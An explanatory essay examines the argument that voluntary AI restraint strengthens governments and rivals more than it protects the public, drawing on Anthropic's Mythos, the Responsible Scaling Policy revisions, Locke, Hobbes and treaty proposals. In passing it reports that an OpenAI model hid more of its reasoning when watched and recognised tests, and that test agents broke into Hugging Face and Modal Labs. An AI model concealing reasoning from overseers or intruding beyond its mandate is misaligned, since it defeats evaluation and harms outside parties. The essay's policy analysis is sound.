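# The argument that voluntary AI restraint strengthens governments more than it protects the public

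## What the argument claims

Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) safety advocacy argue that when companies or citizens give up an AI capability that a government or rival keeps, this mainly strengthens the government or rival and leaves the public no safer. The argument is relevant to most proposals to slow AI development or keep powerful models out of general circulation.

A case from the spring of 2026 fits the pattern these critics describe. In April Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released a model named Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, because it judged the model's ability to break into computer systems too dangerous for a wider release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence for the United States, was using the model, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*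 (2026). The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Most other recipients were searching their own systems for weaknesses. It was unclear in April how the NSA was using the model, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* later relayed a Financial Times report of offensive use. Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

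Someone who worries about hackers sees an access list that keeps a dangerous tool in few hands, while someone who worries about the state sees that the same list includes a spy agency and that the people it might watch have nothing comparable.

### Three ways of giving up capability

Restraint, in this debate, means deliberately not building, releasing or using an AI capability that one could have. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time. Any fixed boundary for them soon becomes outdated. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, which the writer Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, participants suggested banning models that took more computing power to train than GPT-4. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, predicted that laboratories would stay below such a limit with models that had fewer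 parameters and used them more efficiently.

A company can give up capability in at least three ways, which affect a government's relative power differently, and it can do all three at once. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) recounts that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had postponed the training of its next model, stopped the general release of new frontier models and asked Congress for a law.

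Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of making a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. A government agency that rents its AI from Anthropic also gets nothing new in those weeks, so not building does little for a government that relies on the same supplier as everyone else. The advantage goes to whoever is still training, whether that is another company, a foreign state, or one's own government if it has its own programme. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because, by his account, the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. Six weeks is more than a tenth of a one-year lead.

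Declining to build more powerful models also leaves the use of existing ones unchanged. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026) says developers could stop work on anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT exactly as they do now. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, proposes building this distinction into hardware by ending production of chips that can train new frontier models while allowing chips that only run approved ones. Under a scheme like that, an agency with a restricted model would presumably keep it while the public still went without, so the gap between them would stop growing from new training but would not close.

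Withholding a finished model is different because the capability already exists and somebody has it. The developer chooses who gets access, and a government is well placed to be chosen. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes federal agencies seeking access to Mythos Preview within days of its launch. An agency with access is no more capable in absolute terms than it would be after a general release, but it has an advantage over everyone who lacks the model, including people who might have used it to find and repair flaws the agency could exploit. Of the three acts, this one most directly widens the gap in capability between a government and its citizens. It also keeps the model from criminals, which was Anthropic's reason for withholding it.

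Open-weight models are the opposite case, because their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with the hardware can then run it. After publication, no company can withdraw the model and no official can limit it to a list of permitted users, so these developers can exercise restraint only before they publish. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) expresses sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere. He finds it natural to wish that such an important technology should not be "dominated by a small group of people in one country".

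The remaining act is accepting government control. A company that does so gives up the decision but can go on building as fast as officials allow, so the act is not restraint in itself. A government gains from this even if it never runs a model, because it can now stop a product, delay it, or ask for something in return for permission. Anthropic has endorsed such a power in principle. In June 2026 the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from two models, and it shut both down for everyone. The company objected to the manner of the order but repeated that government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted a statutory process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In November Amodei went further and proposed government authority to block models that fail independent tests, along with a waiting period of 60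 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successors.

The reply from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, sums up the critics' worry. He complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI (making it pursue the aims its makers intend) and none on aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. Le Pogam runs an AI company and has an interest in lighter rules, which is a reason to check his claim about regulators but doesn't make it false.

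### The premises

Critics mostly state the argument in fragments, a remark about regulators in one place and a warning about China in another. Reconstructed as a chain, it has five premises:

1. The capability confers power: whoever has it can do things to others that would otherwise be impossible or too expensive.
2. The restriction binds some parties and exempts a powerful actor, either by its wording or because nobody can enforce it against that actor.
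3. The powerful actor will keep the capability, or extend it, while the others hold back.
4. The actor's gain over the others makes abuse more likely.
5. The danger that this adds exceeds the danger that the restraint removes.

Together, these premises imply that the restraint leaves people worse off, and the conclusion depends on every one of them. If a restriction binds the government too, for example, the government is no longer exempt, and the remaining premises don't support the conclusion.

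The first four are claims of fact, but testing them requires different kinds of evidence. Whether a capability confers power depends partly on technical facts and partly on who else has something similar. In June 2026 more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). If they are right, the holders of Mythos have a smaller edge than its reputation suggests. Who is exempt depends on what the rule says and who could enforce it. The claim that an exempt actor will keep or extend its capability is a prediction about behaviour. The claim that greater power leads to greater abuse is probably the hardest to test, because it depends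 on courts, elections, the press and the habits of officials. Calling something "abuse" also requires a judgement about what a state may rightly do.

The fifth premise is a value judgment, though it depends partly on how probable each harm is and how much restraint changes that probability. It requires weighing a durable tyranny against an engineered pandemic, and two people with identical forecasts could disagree about how to do that.

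In 2023, Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance of catastrophe or steep decline over the next century *without* AI at more than 50%. He still did not conclude that AI should go ahead at full speed, because he thought short, carefully designed pauses could reduce the first risk a good deal while hardly raising the second. The argument about powerful actors should be judged the same way, by how much a particular act of restraint adds to one danger and takes from the other, rather than by which danger is larger overall.

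How much of the disagreement is about values is debatable. Belrose persuaded David Manheim, who argued for a regulated pause in the 2023 debate, that the vast majority of the differences were about predictions. That may not be true of the dispute over voluntary restraint, because most participants in the 2023 debate were arguing about whether alignment research and treaties would succeed. Quintin Pope, who regarded centralised power as the biggest threat from AI, was something of an exception.

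### Who gains, and what restraint is for

Pope's concern is usually called concentration of power, meaning that one actor or a few can impose their will without effective checks. He thought AI made this more likely because AI systems could be more loyal servants than humans, and because they let people who already have money or political power turn those resources into intelligence more efficiently. He would have supported rules that helped small laboratories catch up or limited uses of AI that centralise power, but he opposed rules that concentrated AI in a few supposedly safer corporations.

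The powerful actor in this argument could be any of three parties. In the NSA case and in Le Pogam's complaint, it is one's own government, which may be exempt because it writes the rules or because a company chooses to supply it.

A rival state is exempt simply because nobody can make it comply. Alexander observed that if the United States pauses and China does not, the only change is that China catches up. Belrose expected governments outside a pause to court AI investment to get ahead, and the least safety-conscious researchers to join laboratories there. A rival may also gain access to a model that is withheld from the public. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted against Mythos partly because it suspected a China-linked group had obtained access. Nobody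 has publicly confirmed the suspicion.

People tend to forget that the leading company may also benefit from restraint. While Anthropic was postponing its training run, Google had released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October, a contrast at least one commentator noticed. A weakly enforced pause also mainly restrains the companies that care most about safety, since they are the most likely to obey it. Le Pogam adds that established firms with large legal teams can shape the rules and shut out newcomers.

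The advice depends on which actor one fears. If it is a rival state, the argument favours giving one's own government the best models available, but that is the outcome to avoid if one fears that government. A person who fears the leading company will probably want a regulator strong enough to restrain it, which also strengthens the government. Amodei's position contains some of this tension. He would let the American government block models, and he rejects a full pause because, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

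Restraint, however, is meant to prevent misuse, accidents and loss of control. The most familiar of these dangers is widespread misuse, in which a capability that would let a few experts do great harm reaches thousands of people, some of whom want to do harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names cyberattacks and biological weapons. Accidents are unintended harms from a system that fails or does something its users did not foresee. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues its own ends and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

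Some ways of giving up capability reduce these dangers more than others. Withholding a hacking model from the public keeps strangers from using it, but does not protect against a model that its developer cannot control, because that model is already running on the developer's own machines. Not building a model prevents every danger it would have brought, but does not reduce the dangers from existing models. Government control helps to the extent that officials can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, which nobody should take for granted. Rodriguez reports that Astra, an OpenAI model with strong hacking abilities, recognised around half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

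### Alone, on condition, or together

One-sided restraint is restraint by one party with no matching commitment from the others. Scott Alexander opposes a strategy built on it, which he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He still supports advocacy for a global pause, which Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges while arguing against him in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

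Conditional restraint is a promise to hold back if, and as long as, named others do the same. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which one laboratory acts first. It stops its frontier training on terms it sets for itself, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if the others do not follow. He grants that conditions create a difficulty, since a company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing. OpenAI's safety framework has included a similar but weaker condition since 2025, which allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

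Under coordinated restraint, all the parties able to build the technology, including governments, agree to hold back together. The version that Muhammad Amir, an international relations researcher, takes most seriously in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* is a slowdown limited to the most capable systems, which begins when they cross agreed risk thresholds. It depends on verification, the parties' means of checking that the others comply. Amir doubts that such means exist, because inspectors cannot examine a model the way they examine a reactor. The researchers in Mint would monitor the chips instead. They estimate that training well beyond the present frontier would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which is hard to hide.

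Critics of restraint argue that giving up capability while a powerful actor stays exempt mainly strengthens that actor. Advocates of coordinated restraint argue that a restriction lowers the risk for everyone if it also binds governments. Defenders of one-sided restraint argue that one party can reduce the danger by stopping, even if the others carry on.

Advocates of coordination can accept nearly everything the critics say about exempt actors and treat it as a reason to end the exemption. Those who would stop alone have to show instead that the exempt actor gains less than the critics suppose, or that stopping removes enough danger to justify that gain.

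## The case that restraint strengthens those it does not bind

John Locke made a version of this argument in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He considered why people would leave the state of nature, his term for life without government, to live under an absolute monarch. In the state of nature, people have no common judge and suffer at one another's hands. Defenders of absolute monarchy offered laws and courts to settle quarrels between subjects, while the ruler was subject to neither. Locke thought nobody sensible would agree to this. In section 93 he compares those who do to people who guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

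Locke objects to this bargain in section 137 because people who submit to a ruler's unlimited power have "disarmed themselves, and armed him". He thinks anyone who faces one man with 100,000 others under his command is much worse off than someone in the state of nature, who faces 100,000 separate men but can at least fight back on equal terms. This holds even if the ruler is not wicked, because nobody can know that his will is any better than other people's, and he has 100,000 times the force to impose it.

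Critics of AI restraint can make Locke's argument by substituting a powerful model for arms. With Mythos Preview, the hackers Anthropic worried about are Locke's foxes, and the spy agency with access is his lion. Locke also answers those who trust the officials now in charge. In section 94, he supposes that early peoples gave one good man power without conditions, and that time then brought "successors of another stamp". Similarly, citizens who give up a capability but let a decent government keep it are also leaving it to the next government.

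The comparison is weaker when applied to AI, though, because it assumes that each of the 100,000 can do only about one man's worth of harm. Someone with a model that helps them make a pandemic virus could do far more. If even a few people in 100,000 would use a model that way, scattered power is no longer the safer kind. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much harm one malicious person can do with a frontier model, a question Locke can't help answer.

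Locke thought life in the state of nature was miserable, and his remedy was a government bound by its own laws, not a public that stayed armed. He wrote that nobody in civil society may be exempt from its laws (section 94), and that legislators should disperse after making laws and live under them like everyone else (section 143). On AI, that puts him closer to those who would extend a restriction to the government than to those who want no restriction. But he conceded that standing laws can do much less to direct the power over war, peace and foreign affairs, so a country has to rely on the prudence of whoever holds that power (section 147). Intelligence agencies and armed forces work in that area, and they are the parts of government with the most use for a hacking model.

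### Exclusive access

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, made a similar argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) about *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper from the same year. The white paper proposed safety standards for frontier models and an authority to enforce them, perhaps by licensing. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI and Google.

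Howard argues that a large AI model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so its maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If a regulator demands that guarantee, the maker has to keep the model from the public and offer a narrow service instead, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. People inside the company still have the full model. They can fine-tune it (train it further on new data), study and change its parameters, and use it to help build the next one, which widens their lead.

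He then asked what ambitious people would do in such a world. Some would steal a model or bribe someone for a copy. Companies and governments with money would train their own, which he estimated would cost around $100 million for a model like GPT-4. Others would seek jobs at the companies that hold the models or in the government departments that decide who may have them. A licensing board would attract them most of all, since it would have the final say over who builds the technology. Howard thought such a board could become "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

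Enforcing a limit on AI training would also give governments more power. Howard argued that it would eventually require surveillance of personal computers, because the chips that train AI models are the same kind that run computer games, and people can connect their machines over the internet to train a model together. He quoted Yonadav Shavit, who had designed a scheme for monitoring AI chips but called policing citizens' own computers highly unacceptable on ethical grounds. A government that built such a surveillance system could use it for other purposes, even if AI turned out to be much less dangerous than expected.

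Howard claims both that nobody can stop models from spreading, because they are only numbers and easy to copy, and that restrictions will concentrate power in a few hands. If models leak so easily, the concentration shouldn't last. He answers that leaks favour the rich and the ruthless, so companies, governments and organised crime would get full models while people who obey the law would not. This is plausible, and it makes his argument a special case of the complaint that rules mainly bind people who obey them.

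Howard would regulate how people use AI. Anyone who caused harm with a model would be liable, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and in some cases undergo an audit. He would also publish the models, because he thinks most people aren't malicious and would use them to protect themselves and each other.

The most direct reply is that liability comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is an epidemic. Howard suggests securing dangerous equipment, such as benchtop DNA printers, but concedes that securing all of them would be a big job. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs only one unsecured printer. Howard also advises against haste, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answer such advice in general terms in *Pitfalls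 of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that lawmakers who demand too much evidence before they act will systematically neglect certain risks.

Some of the essay is now out of date. Howard held that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity", since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about 700 agents joined the attack, according to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Rules that begin when a customer uses a model would have applied too late to protect Hugging Face. The fear of home surveillance is also somewhat less persuasive now. If frontier training is as hard to hide as the researchers in Mint believe, inspectors can monitor data centres and don't need to monitor gamers.

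Howard also feared that the companies holding the models would become more powerful than any state. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order to cut off foreign nationals, which suggests that for now a state can still command a company. Access did become exclusive, but Anthropic chose the Mythos users itself, without a licensing board. This supports Howard's claim that unequal access matters but weakens his claim that licensing causes it. He also lists other causes, such as Google's data, in-house chips and data centres. Critics of licensing have to show how much it would add to the concentration that money and data already produce.

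### Warnings that bring in the state

People who warn about AI have to say how powerful it is. Officials may be persuaded of the power but do little about the danger, in which case the warning leads a government to want the technology for itself.

Adam Thierer makes a case of this kind in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. He notes that calls for nationalisation followed the debut of ChatGPT and returned after Anthropic warned that Mythos was too powerful for immediate release. By June, Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing that the government own half of the large AI companies. Senior Trump administration officials had reportedly held preliminary talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about buying shares or taking part of the profits.

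Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and shareholdings or profit-sharing "soft", and he rejects both. He thinks markets show which ideas work because many firms try different things. If the government were a co-owner, officials would decide which firms to support and which technical approaches go ahead. He thinks the history of state control over communications technology shows a danger to free speech as well as to innovation.

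Part ownership would also make it harder for a government to restrain the companies. It would earn money from the models it was supposed to hold back, so limiting them would reduce its income and perhaps its access to them. The public would have good reason to doubt that the government would rule against its own interests.

Anthropic's experience is some of the best evidence that warnings get redirected. In 2023 the company adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. It hoped that when a model crossed one of the policy's thresholds, the evidence would persuade governments to require similar safeguards from everyone. Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) conceded that governments had acted slowly, that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had made little headway at the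 federal level. Yet when Mythos appeared, officials moved much faster to obtain it than they had to regulate AI.

The redirection was incomplete, however. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped inform these rules. The advocates had asked for roughly this, though in the United States the rules came from states rather than the federal government.

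Thierer's sequence of events also does not prove that safety warnings create official interest in AI. They probably hasten it more than they create it. Nationalisation proposals came after the warnings, but he lists job protection and wealth-sharing among the usual motives for political control, and people can have those motives without hearing any warnings. An intelligence agency would presumably be interested in a strong hacking model whether or not its developer had called it dangerous. If Anthropic had said nothing, the agency might have obtained the model anyway, and the public would have known less about it.

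A more general form of the worry comes from public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats officials as having interests of their own. On this view, regulation tends to drift from its stated purpose towards benefiting the firms and agencies that can shape it. *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a forum post about the economist's views, reports that Cochrane would rely on the rule of law, competition and stronger democratic institutions instead of pre-emptive rules. One reader agreed that governments would regulate AI badly and therefore preferred an international pause, which requires less technical competence from officials. Distrust of officials can thus lead to a stricter policy as well as a looser one, since a simple prohibition gives them fewer favours to hand out than a licensing scheme does.

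Thierer would accept broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. His case is strongest against government ownership, and it has little bearing on a company that delays its own training run.

### Work that moves elsewhere

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that a pause in some countries would change where AI research happens, and who does it, more than whether it happens. She expected research to move to laxer countries, and illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries to train models remotely on hardware abroad. Such laboratories would presumably care less about safety than legal ones. The pause would then shift capability towards people it didn't reach, who would on average be less careful than those who obeyed.

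Belrose thought a pause would also harm safety research. Alignment researchers learn by trying a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, and officials might have to approve their projects first, in case the results also made models more capable. She cited the years before GPT-3, when the field had no strong models to study and spent its time on philosophical argument and theory that, in her judgement, achieved very little.

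Her other worry was a sudden jump when a pause ends. Most proposals would stop the training of new models but leave chip research alone. Between 2006 and 2021, computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately, and models might advance too fast for anyone to notice and correct mistakes. Belrose thought nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from jumps of this kind. She also expected a pause to end abruptly, because countries outside it would be catching up and political pressure to lift it would grow.

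The same formula gives much smaller numbers for the delays that companies have made or proposed. One year adds about 32 percent and six weeks about 3 percent. Researchers also collect untested ideas during a pause, so the true jump would be larger than chips alone would produce. Even so, the objection is strongest against a long pause that ends suddenly and weak against a delay of several weeks.

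One reader of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* called its picture of a pause a straw man. The reader complained that Belrose had described a temporary measure by a few countries, while advocates wanted a stop-gap that would make stronger international regulation possible. David Manheim, for example, had proposed a monitoring agency, modeled on the American drug regulator, that would readily approve small or familiar systems and examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Another participant couldn't see the difference between a stop-gap and a temporary measure. They differ if the stop-gap leads to international regulation, because that would reach many of the places to which research might otherwise move. Belrose expected that such regulation would never come, since every country stands to gain a great deal by refusing to sign an agreement or by cheating on it. She also opposed a global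 pause on principle, because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

No government imposed the pause Belrose argued against, so her forecasts about illegal laboratories and departing researchers remain untested, but her account of alignment can be checked against later events. In 2023 she found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. She also thought ordinary training would almost certainly weaken any secret plan a model had, because training acts on everything inside the model. Three years later, the testers of OpenAI's Astra could not vouch for its safety.

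Researchers did get their stronger models in those years, with mixed results. Anthropic developed better methods for blocking dangerous requests, but it also reports that the science of evaluation is too immature to determine whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company cannot confidently say they are safe, but the tests do not show that they are dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Belrose was right that alignment research depends on trying things and correcting mistakes, but here new models arrived faster than researchers could make the corrections, which is an argument for slowing down.

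### Obedient systems

The mechanisms so far concern who has a model, but another concerns what happens if safety research succeeds. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Belrose quotes, calls an assistant aligned with its operator when it tries its hardest to do what the operator wants. This definition doesn't specify who the operator is or what they want, so under it a better-aligned system is a better tool for whoever gives the orders.

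Locke's ruler needed 100,000 people to obey him, and people can desert, leak documents or refuse. Locke observed in section 139 that even a general who could send a soldier to near-certain death could not take a penny of the soldier's money, because the obedience existed only for the sake of defence. An AI system that carries out any instruction removes this limit, and is the loyal servant that Quintin Pope feared. Someone planning mass surveillance or a coup with an unreliable system has to worry that it will fail or expose him, and alignment research removes that worry. If a developer holds a model back until it is dependable and then supplies it only to the government, the government gets a better tool than it would have if the developer had rushed.

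Unreliable AI is a poor protection against tyranny, however, since it can harm people who are not tyrants. A ruler might also use it anyway and leave others to suffer from its mistakes. A more useful reply is that alignment need not aim at obedience to an operator. A developer can train a model to follow published principles that limit what any operator may ask of it. Anthropic's safety goals of February 2026 include systematic measures to ensure that Claude follows its constitution, the document setting out how it should behave. Another goal is to keep central records of important development work and have AI search them for suspicious conduct by human and AI insiders.

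How much this helps depends on who controls the training. A company that can teach a model to refuse improper orders can usually also produce a version that doesn't refuse, and a government can ask for one. Anthropic describes these goals as nonbinding and judges its own progress towards them. So the worry about obedient systems is a reason to limit the people who command them and to let outsiders check the training, not a reason to prefer systems that nobody can control.

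### The version about rivals

When the powerful actor is a rival, the argument depends only on someone continuing while others hold back, so even people who trust their own government can accept it. In a familiar example from arms control, the Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. In AI, the most developed statement of the argument comes from Anthropic, which used it in February 2026 to justify weakening its own pledge.

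Under the if-then commitments of the original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place when a model reached a certain level of capability, for instance in biology. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

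Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It said that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

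Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Ambiguous test results made a weak public case for joint action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards for later models looked impossible for one company to achieve. The company cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from theft, according to which the highest security standard is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community. This connects the two versions of the critics' argument, because a company that wants to keep its models from a rival state may have to bring in its own government's security agencies, which other critics fear.

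Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A strict pledge by one party may therefore reduce what everyone else learns about the danger, even if that party does not fall behind.

The change was in one respect smaller than the headlines suggested, because the old pledge was already formally conditional. The first version of its escape clause allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version was broader and let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. According to Williams and Freund,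 Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could relax if others didn't match them, but now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

People who had relied on the pledge were less forgiving. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise, though he pointed out that the company had always kept the right to revise it. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy to him as conditional on what other companies did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments. Rivals have little reason to match a promise that its maker can reinterpret under pressure.

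Anthropic's reasoning has the same form as the critics' argument but concerns a different harm. The company fears that careless developers will cause accidents and make misuse easier. It doesn't say that they will oppress anyone. Someone who worries about concentrated power can accept its premise that others will carry on, but needs a separate reason to think they would abuse their lead.

Another problem with this reasoning is that every developer that considers itself more careful than the rest can use it to justify continuing, and most developers probably do consider themselves careful. If they all accept it, nobody stops, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves the whole group worse off. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should press governments hard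 for binding rules, and in March 2026 they found that Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning required. Amodei's later essays on pacing AI development partly answer that criticism.

They also think Anthropic undervalued what a pause would have communicated. A company that stops at its own expense gives others strong evidence that it believes its warnings, and this might have pushed governments towards a rule for everyone. A company won't have the same effect if it calls the risk unacceptable in a report and then justifies releasing the model. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break.

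By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones take over, had "not yet arisen" in February 2026. The argument was a forecast, and Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, which took effect in April, that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. The six-week postponement in November, made without a matching promise from its competitors, is too short to show whether the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

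## The case for restraint that binds governments too

Thomas Hobbes stated the condition for this kind of restraint in *Leviathan* (1651). In his state of nature, everyone has a right to everything, including any means of attack they think they need, so nobody is safe. Hobbes argues in chapter 14 that to escape this condition, a person should be willing to lay down this right "when others are so too", and should keep only as much liberty against other people as he would let them have against him. If the others refuse, he has no reason to give up his, because he would "expose himself to prey".

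Critics of one-sided restraint can agree with all of that. Hobbes goes further and asks how to get the others to disarm too. If everyone prefers a general peace and will keep it once they are sure the others will (game theorists call this an assurance game), the difficulty is making them sure. Hobbes did not think promises alone could do that. He writes in the same chapter that whoever keeps their side of an agreement first cannot know that the other side will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed unless people also fear some power that can punish them.

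For Hobbes that power is the sovereign, and the critics' complaint applies to him. According to chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, subjects make their covenant with one another and not with the sovereign, who therefore cannot break it. He keeps the right that everyone else has given up, which makes him the lion in Locke's comparison. A government that forbids its citizens to have powerful AI but continues its own programme is in the same position.

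Governments have no higher authority to enforce agreements between them, so if they want to hold back together, each has to join an agreement and they need another way to be sure the others will comply. The main proposals for AI rely on verification, with sanctions or force against anyone who breaks the rules.

### What advocates ask of governments

Leading advocates of a halt want it to apply to their own governments too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it with current methods. In a March 2023 essay for Time, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone may use for training,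 lowering the cap as methods improve. A military would have to give up any classified training programme above the cap. It might also have to bomb a data centre in a country that refused to join, and Yudkowsky said governments should be willing to do so.

Later the same year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft text that borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed version so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Each signatory government would promise not to develop it or let anyone within its borders do so. Because nobody knows how much further progress would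 produce such a system, the promise also covers activities that materially advance towards one.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. It bans any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller ones need none. It also caps further training of an existing model at 10²³ operations. These limits apply to governments as well as companies, but the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

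The draft agreement covers armed forces and intelligence agencies, but at sensitive sites it allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues recognise that these institutions may want no monitoring at all, but insist that someone must still verify that their computers are not doing banned work. They also admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

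However, governments would keep the models they already have. The draft restricts training but lets existing models keep running, so it would freeze the NSA's advantage over the public without removing it, as the chip scheme in Mint would. Scher and colleagues thought existing models could safely stay in use because, as of August 2025, they did not seem able to do much to bring superintelligence closer. They made that judgement before Mythos and before the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

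The break-in changed what some developers were willing to say. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had forced the company to pause its training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark were among the signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

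The signatories ask for much less than MIRI does. Fortune (2026) quotes their statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A government could do everything they ask without limiting its own military. Pacing the whole frontier would presumably cover a state laboratory working there, but the signatories leave that question to whoever designs the tools. Fortune describes the wording as careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract so many signatures from competing companies.

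The signatories work for companies that the American government can already restrain. Officials had recently made OpenAI delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model and split it into restricted tiers. But Washington lacks a way to slow the companies it does not control, and to show other governments that it is slowing down too.

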